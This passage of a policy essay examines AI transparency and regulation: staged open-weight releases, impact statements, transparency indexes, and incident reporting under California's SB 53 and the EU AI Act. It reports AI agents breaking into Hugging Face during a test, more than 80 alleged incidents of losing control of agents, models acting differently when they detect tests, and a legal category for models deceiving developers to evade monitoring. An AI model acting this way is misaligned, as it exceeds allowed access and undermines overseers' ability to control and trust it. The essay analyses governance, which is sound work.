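Others want legal duties, because a company that promises to have its model tested usually also chooses the tester. Seger and colleagues warn that the company may pick an auditor who shares its view of the risks or has a financial reason not to embarrass it. They want governments to consider requiring audits of the most dangerous models and requiring companies to respond to the results.

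Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. A company that releases a model in stages gives its rivals time to win customers, unless the law requires them to do the same. Its restraint may achieve little anyway. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Outsiders also could not check whether companies followed their own safety policies. Meta had just released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment under its own policy, which did not require one.

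The law can intervene before or after harm occurs. Regulators can require tests or a licence before a company publishes a model. Courts can make a company pay for harm it should have foreseen, which leaves it free to choose its own precautions. But it is hard to prove who caused the harm if a criminal altered the model first, and courts cannot retrieve weights that have been published. Seger and colleagues conclude that only regulation can enforce precautions before release and that liability should supplement it, but they do not specify the exact mix.

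They also take seriously the complaint by Andrew Ng and others that companies with closed models may exaggerate the danger to hold back competitors. Large companies can more easily afford to comply with regulation, and may gain too much influence over the regulator. National laws also have limited reach, since a US law would not by itself stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that Americans can download.

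The case for legal duties is strongest where one careless release could cause great harm, because restraint by every other company then offers little protection. For less dangerous models, voluntary standards may be enough, and mistakes in those standards are easier to correct. Seger and colleagues suggest that standards bodies start by defining which parts of a model a developer can safely publish, with open-source communities closely involved. Governments could later turn these standards into law.

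### Publishing later or in tiers

Some developers look for an option between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed permanently. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiers, in which a model's openness depends on how well the developer has shown that it is safe. This reverses the burden of proof favoured by Kapoor and colleagues, because the developer must provide credible evidence that it can control the risk.

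Tse and colleagues add that the limits should be stricter for open models than for closed models with the same abilities, because developers of closed models can still correct a misjudgement after release. They also consider how well society can cope with misuse. An unchanged model may therefore become safe to publish later, for instance because defenders have fixed the software it could attack.

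Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. The model had become much better at exploiting security holes, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. It scored 54.4% on one test of attacks against well-protected software, compared with 24.4% for the previous version. Z.AI had trained the model to find such holes but had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them. The company offered the model through its API at once and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security firms and other partners tested it.

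Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning that open models this good at hacking would probably make the threat much worse. OpenAI had a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models, but GLM-5.3's scores supported the concern. Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is more dangerous than expected, but it leaves very little time to repair the software that hospitals, banks and power companies use.

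### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the danger in the model itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at attacking software during training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

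It then measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the software, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the software run an attacker's code. A version trained on all the material succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the published version.

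Moonshot tested the model both with and without the removed material, so the comparison is unusually informative. Twice as many attacks failed without the material, which indicates that removing such material can weaken a dangerous skill, but most of the skill remained. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test, according to Constantin, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since then. A model that learns to program very well may also learn most of what it needs for hacking, or Moonshot may have missed some of the material. We can't tell which from these two scores.

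Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing a model that was better at hacking than anything already available, but it did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. It said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that defenders need capable models to check old software that nobody else reviews. By Moonshot's own count, another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so the removal took K3.1 Pro from above its rival to below it. That matters if a release is judged by the risk it adds, but much less if it is judged by how much harm the model could do.

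The scores also do not show whether the reduction will last. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model on hacking material, and Moonshot's comparison does not cover the effect of doing so. Other researchers can test this on the published version, but they cannot repeat the original comparison because only Moonshot has the version trained on all the material.

Outside tests give a better idea of how capable the published model is. In July 2026, US and British government testers found the older Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On 8 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an Anthropic model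 from June on new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. On this measure, Moonshot had extended what freely available models could do, even after removing the material.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. That difference is too small to rank them. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model broke into the institute's hardest network, and none of the networks had people defending them, so the results may not apply to a well-protected company. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and can block dangerous requests, whereas K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's hacking tasks.

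## What impact statements reveal

A developer that keeps its model closed can still publish an impact statement. Writing one costs little compared with training a model, and publishing it doesn't give attackers anything they can run. The statement can also include information that nobody could work out from the weights, such as which tests the company ran and whom it expects the system to affect. But readers see only what the developer chose to include, and they often can't check it.

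### How an impact assessment works

Suppose a city wants to use an AI system to rank applicants for public housing. Its staff first set the scope, including which decisions the system will influence and for how long. They list the people it could affect, then estimate the effects, such as how often the system would wrongly move a disabled applicant down the list. They compare the system with alternatives, perhaps a simple points scheme or more caseworkers. They consult applicants and tenants' groups, who may know of problems the staff have missed. Finally, the city publishes the assessment and acts on it, for instance by adding a right of appeal or dropping the plan.

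The comparison with alternatives is easy to leave out. Without it, the city could describe every harm honestly without considering whether it needs the system.

The best-known model is the environmental impact statement. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write one before they carry out or approve a project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a highway. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers them in the final version. The agency must also consider reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead with the project.

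The law does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option, but it works because people the project would harm can sue. A judge who finds that the agency ignored a serious effect or a reasonable alternative can cancel the approval until the agency does the analysis properly. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement must cover, which weakened the threat of a lawsuit but did not remove it.

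AI differs from highways in two ways that matter for impact statements. A highway needs official approval, which a court can cancel, whereas an AI company can usually release a model without anyone's permission. Opponents of a highway can also count the fish in the river themselves, but people who doubt a company's account of its closed model can test the model only as far as the company allows.

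### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impacts, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Technical reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a team of ethics experts. Authors had little guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) cites research showing that many were unsure how their statements would be judged.

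*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theoretical work, at 25%, and least common in research on the social aspects of machine learning, at 1%.

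The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights, so outsiders could read a detailed discussion of its effects but could not inspect the model.

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times per statement, compared with 0.6 for "limitation". Counting words is crude, since an author who promises to reduce negative effects adds to the negative count. Still, the result fits the authors' incentives, because their reviewers would decide whether to accept the paper.

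Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements closely, sorted the effects mentioned into areas such as privacy, labour and the environment, and noted how specific and how certain the authors were. Privacy and fairness also came up often in the full collection. Statements like these can show which dangers a field already recognises, but they are less useful for finding the ones it has overlooked. The range of writers was narrow too. Two thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one at an African institution.

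NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after its organisers surveyed authors and concluded that they wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The conference introduced a checklist instead, with a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society anywhere in the paper.

Authors can answer "No" and give a reason. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, says in its checklist that it briefly mentions a benefit to society but no harms. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), which concerns software that divides images into objects, answers that any effects are indirect and depend on how people later use such software. These two papers show that an author can now complete the checklist without considering any harm, but not how common such answers are.

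The experiment does not prove that impact statements fail. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had little guidance and few examples to follow in this first year, and that some investigated ethical problems thoroughly. Even among theorists, three quarters wrote something although they could have opted out.

### Assessments by governments and other users

Canada's federal government assesses the use of a system instead of the research behind it. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, its staff must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, an online questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the score is reduced by 15%.

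The level determines what the department must do next. At the two highest levels, for example, a person must make the final decision. The department that wants the system answers the assessment's questions itself, but it must publish the results. The rule does not cover private companies' own use of AI.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment for many uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must carry out the assessment, rather than the company that developed it. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

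Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

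The deployer does not have to compare the system with alternatives. It must send the results to the national authority that supervises such products, but Article 27 does not require it to publish them. It also does not have to consult the people affected, although the Act's preamble encourages it to. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, considers such consultation essential.

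Nobody can yet say how good these assessments will be, because the duty to carry them out does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July. In the Council of the EU's text of the amendments, lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that even after the duty starts, systems already on the market will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

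AI companies have their own version, the system card, which describes a new model's abilities, the company's tests for dangerous behaviour and its safeguards. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they use such evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some laws, such as those in some US states, require companies to publish safety frameworks, but otherwise companies largely decide what to include.

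| Statement | Who writes it | When | Who can read it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement (2020) | Researchers | With the finished paper | Everyone | Reviewers could refer the paper to ethics experts |
| Canada's assessment | The department using the system | Before use | Everyone | Stricter duties at higher impact levels |
| EU Article 27 assessment | The organisation using the system | Before first use, from December 2027 | The supervising authority | The authority receives the results, but the user need not wait for approval |
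| System card | The developer | Usually at release | Everyone | Nothing automatic |

### What AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what the developers of large general-purpose models tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and labour that went into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

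The average final score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the image-model company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about how they had built their models, earning an average of 9.2 of the 34 points available. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model, and ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building it.

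The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell, partly because the index changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. In 2024, all 14 companies in the index submitted reports about themselves. In 2025, only seven did, so the researchers compiled the information for the other six, including the two that tied for the lowest score.

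Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and the French company Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's dropped by two.

Companies with open-weight models scored about 50 on average, compared with 35 for the rest. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The three most influential open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30, even though the index gives companies a point for making their weights public. Kapoor and Bommasani, who worked on the index, also wrote the defence of open models described earlier, but its results are hardly favourable to open developers.

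Those three open developers disclose different things from three leading closed ones. The table shows the share of points that Wan and colleagues awarded to each group on four topics.

| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
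| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and structure, so an open developer gains little by hiding them. Releasing the model gives the developer no similar reason to write about risks. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about risks and safeguards but kept basic facts about their models secret. Weights and documents therefore provide different information, and many companies publish only one of them.

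The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was true. The models it covers were current in May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Readers can trust a reported test more if outsiders can repeat it, which requires access to the model and to the company's test questions and code. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied enough material for others to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM's risk tests were repeatable. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a model's performance came from memorisation.

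In autumn 2026, Moonshot AI published an account of Kimi K3.1 Pro that contains the kinds of claims companies make in system cards. Because the weights are public, we can sort these claims into those outsiders can check from the document alone, those they can check with the model, and those only Moonshot can confirm.

| Moonshot's claim | Can outsiders check it without K3.1 Pro? | Can they check it with the weights? |
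|---|---|---|
| The API costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received | Yes, from the price list | Not needed |
| The model has 2.8 trillion weights | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash succeeded in 85.7% of Moonshot's hacking tasks | Yes, by testing V4.1-Flash, if they have the tasks | Not needed |
| K3.1 Pro succeeded in 81% of the same tasks | No | Yes, if they have the tasks |
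| A version trained on hacking material succeeded in 90.5% | No | No |
| Moonshot removed the hacking material it had identified from the training data | No | No |

Without the model, outsiders can confirm the price and perhaps a rival's score. To check the claims that matter most for safety, they need either the weights or Moonshot's own records. They could repeat the 81% test through the API if Moonshot did not block the requests. Only an auditor with access to Moonshot's training records and unreleased models could check the last two claims.

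Documentation is more useful for learning what a company did than for learning what its model can do, which still requires inspecting the model. IBM, for example, reported that one of its Granite models had cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data, which nobody could have worked out from the weights.

### Obstacles and possible remedies

Nobody can predict all the uses of a general-purpose model. A highway agency knows where its road will go, but the developers of image-analysis software may not know whether a hospital or a police force will use it. Article 27 partly avoids this problem because the organisation using the system must assess its own use and update the assessment when circumstances change, but this still misses effects that no deployer expects. Pre-release tests also help less than they used to because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models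 increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend a system for reporting harms after release, which could help developers and deployers correct their predictions.

Companies also have an interest in making themselves look good. Meta reported that training its Llama 4 models emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, based on the electricity that the data centres drew from local grids, and zero tons after accounting for Meta's purchases of clean energy. Meta published both figures, but a company that wanted to mislead readers could have published only the zero. Fixed definitions would prevent this kind of selection. They would not stop a company from lying or leaving out a bad test result, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommend independent checks and protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

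Even honest authors may write little of substance. The index's earlier editions gave a point for vague descriptions of what a model could do, such as "text generation". The 2025 edition asked which abilities the company had deliberately trained for, and seven companies gave an adequate answer. Narrow questions like this are harder to answer with stock phrases, and the EU's questionnaire could have the same effect. However, the 2026 amendments also let deployers paste in parts of their existing data-protection assessments, which saves work but may encourage them to copy text that does not quite fit.

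Readers may not find what they need even in long statements. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information about six companies, and it found material that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company. All of it was already public, but scattered across many documents. A standard format that puts each answer in the same place would help more than longer documents.

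Companies often say that they cannot disclose more without revealing trade secrets. Some also have legal reasons for secrecy, since a list of training data could help copyright owners sue. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, which is evidence that a business can disclose far more than most do. But IBM's model cost $10 million, so IBM had much less to protect than a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. Security is a weaker excuse than it may seem, because Anthropic and Google had cited it as a reason to withhold other information, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft. To protect real secrets, a company could publish a summary and give the details to a regulator in confidence.

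An impact statement published on the day of release comes too late to influence the decision to release. This matters most for open-weight models, which the developer cannot withdraw. Environmental law requires a draft before the decision, and AI companies could likewise publish one while only a small group of testers has the model. Z.AI's two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 would have been long enough for outsiders to read and criticise a draft, though probably not to repeat difficult tests.

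A company can accurately describe a serious danger in an impact statement and still release the model. But publishing the statement gives other people grounds to act. A hospital can refuse to buy the system, and a court can later ask why the company ignored a danger it had described. Seven of the 13 companies in the index also disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or withhold a model. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise, but they usually depend on the company's own tests to know when a model has reached a threshold.

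A legislature could go further and forbid a release until the developer has filed an adequate statement, as the law requires before a highway is built. Someone would then have to judge whether the statement was adequate. For a closed model, that person would need information and access that ordinary readers do not have.

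## What regulators can learn that the public cannot

A regulator could judge whether a company's account is adequate, because a company may tell officials in confidence what it would not publish. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can help people make a dangerous virus. Publishing the details would help anyone who wanted to make one, but keeping quiet would prevent anyone else from preparing. The developer could instead tell a few officials, who could ask for more tests or warn the laboratories that sell genetic material.

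Confidential reports don't give anyone the model, so they provide only some of the transparency that published weights do. But they can include things that weights don't record, such as an accident during testing or a warning that managers ignored.

### A design for confidential reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different readers different information. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which may help explain how much attention the paper gives to companies' worries.

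| Information | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Training data, computing power, planned training runs, usage statistics | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents, near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Precautions | Safeguards in the model, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

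Under the reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, other developers would learn what a model did in an accident, for example, but not how the company had trained it. Only developers that submit reports would receive them, so none could benefit from others' reports without contributing. Officials would see the reporting company's name, but copies for competitors and outside experts would omit it where possible. Kolt and colleagues do not settle whether competitors should learn about a training technique that makes a model safer, since it may also make the model more useful.

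Another open question is what should trigger a report. A law could require one by a set date, such as a certain number of days before release, or once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Officials can easily check whether a developer met a deadline. A level of ability fits the danger better but is harder to define.

The officials who receive the reports need to be independent and able to protect secrets, understand the technology and act on what they learn. Few agencies have all these qualities, so Kolt and colleagues suggest sending some reports to specialists, such as a cybersecurity agency.

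Companies have reasons to withhold information even when their reports are confidential. A report might damage their reputation, help someone sue them, or put them at a disadvantage to competitors that report nothing. A duty to report test results may also encourage companies to test less. In a voluntary scheme, each company could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it took part in good faith. A law could instead protect companies from liability for what they report and punish those that mislead officials.

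### An incident report in California

California was the first US state to enact a law of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

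These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, usually in a system card. Releasing downloadable weights counts as deploying a model, so large developers of open models have the same duties. Companies can black out trade secrets and sensitive passages, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

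Accidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed
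- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

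Officials must review each report, and they can pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. But SB 53 gives them no power to inspect the model or demand more details. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's public-records law. From 2027, their office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary without company names.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

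### A serious incident below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not have applied. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, and whether it met each of the conditions for that kind is debatable. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every method available to complete the task, and whether a break-in that did little damage shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

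Arnold and Llerena object that officials can't answer such questions without a report. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. Most of these reports could be brief or periodic, which would limit the work involved, and officials could ask for more when something looked serious. A threshold that excludes the best-known AI accident of the year is too high, though a lower one would produce more trivial reports.

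### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena point out that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified there either. Unlike California's law, the Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

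The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU also covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to the environment.

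Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documents about how it trained and tested the model, and to give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Businesses that build on the model get a separate account of its abilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documents or the account for businesses unless the model poses systemic risk. EU lawmakers therefore accepted publication as a substitute for this paperwork for all but the most powerful open models.

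Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries of these only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

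| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| What the public sees | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Safety framework | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents |
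| What goes to the authority | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documents on request; safety framework; model reports; incident reports |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

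The difference in penalties is large. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the maximum European penalty for failing to report as 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The US federal government also required reports under President Biden's 2023 executive order. Developers had to notify it about training runs above 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, say who held the weights, and share the results of tests by people acting as attackers. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify exactly what these reports should contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

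Testers who can use a model learn things that a company might omit from a report. Federal officials now rely on agreements for this access. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, can examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without help. The White House then considered a government review of models before release, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme.

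On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the first deadlines are 31 December, by which Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

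The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply. The companies hire them, which raises Seger and colleagues' worry that developers will choose sympathetic auditors. The audits will help the government only if officials see the findings, and the companies have promised to meet the deadlines but are not legally required to. Still, regular outside checks at six large companies would go further than California's law, which lets a company say that it used no outside evaluators.

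### Models that nobody outside can use

People outside a company cannot download its unreleased models or send them questions. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees doubted that the companies could ever release the strongest ones safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

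The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point, because one of the two models behind it was unreleased. In August OpenAI also said that Astra, a model it had yet to release, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Outsiders learned about Astra's possible abilities and the pause only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

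SB 53 covers some of this. A large developer's safety framework must address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. This is the most direct way a US authority can demand information about unreleased models, and publishing the weights of older models could not replace it.

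California's law lets companies send officials summaries of their assessments, rather than the assessments themselves, every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule. Even three months is slow compared with the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The law also sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that without one, a company can reduce its obligations by investigating less, although in California it must at least follow its own published framework.

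Secrecy also limits what officials can do. SB 53 lets them pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention sharing the summaries about internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because federal agencies are better placed to handle national security threats. They cite Illinois as a state where useful information could stay within an agency that has little ability to act on it.

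The EU has a different gap, because its AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some of the most serious recent incidents happened at that stage.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

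On 2 December, before the public knew the reason, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), from the cybersecurity news site The Record, reports that the US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency, like the companies, saw no immediate threat. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

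The case for secrecy here is strong, because banks and hospitals cannot replace their cryptography in a day and a published method would have helped attackers in the meantime. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often do something similar, telling its maker privately and publishing once it is fixed. If the companies had published the weights of these models, anyone with enough computing power might have been able to repeat the discovery.

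But secrecy left everyone else uncertain about the findings. The Financial Times reported that they did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. Independent cryptographers could not check the companies' assurance that the newer US standards were unaffected. Network managers had to decide how quickly to switch to them without knowing which of their systems were at risk.

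The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it could use the weaknesses it has a duty to protect Americans from. There is no evidence that it has done so, but Kolt and colleagues list misuse by the intended recipients as a risk of confidential reporting. Britain's confirmation helps because a second government has looked at the evidence, although Britain and the United States are close intelligence partners. Countries that received no briefing have to rely on what these two governments say.

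The companies' goodwill also mattered, because SB 53 would not have required them to report a mathematical discovery that had hurt nobody. Such a discovery does not meet the law's definition of an incident.

### What companies leave out

A lawsuit provides the clearest evidence that an authority can learn more than the public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

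Bonta's office did not get this figure from a routine report under SB 53. It had opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, and it then sued under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. As Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2025, existing powers can be enough to act on newly discovered harms. The complaint asks the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and take any profits from the alleged violations.

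OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The case may also discourage other companies from being frank with officials. Legal protection for companies that report would reduce this problem, but if it is too broad, a company could report its worst conduct to escape punishment. A narrower rule could bar officials from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts in other ways.

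Outsiders can more easily notice a missing document when the company was supposed to publish it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI had owed these assessments only to a regulator, the Midas Project could not have known they were missing.

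Companies may also interpret their reporting duties narrowly. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a service programmers use to share software. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the uncertain scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this.

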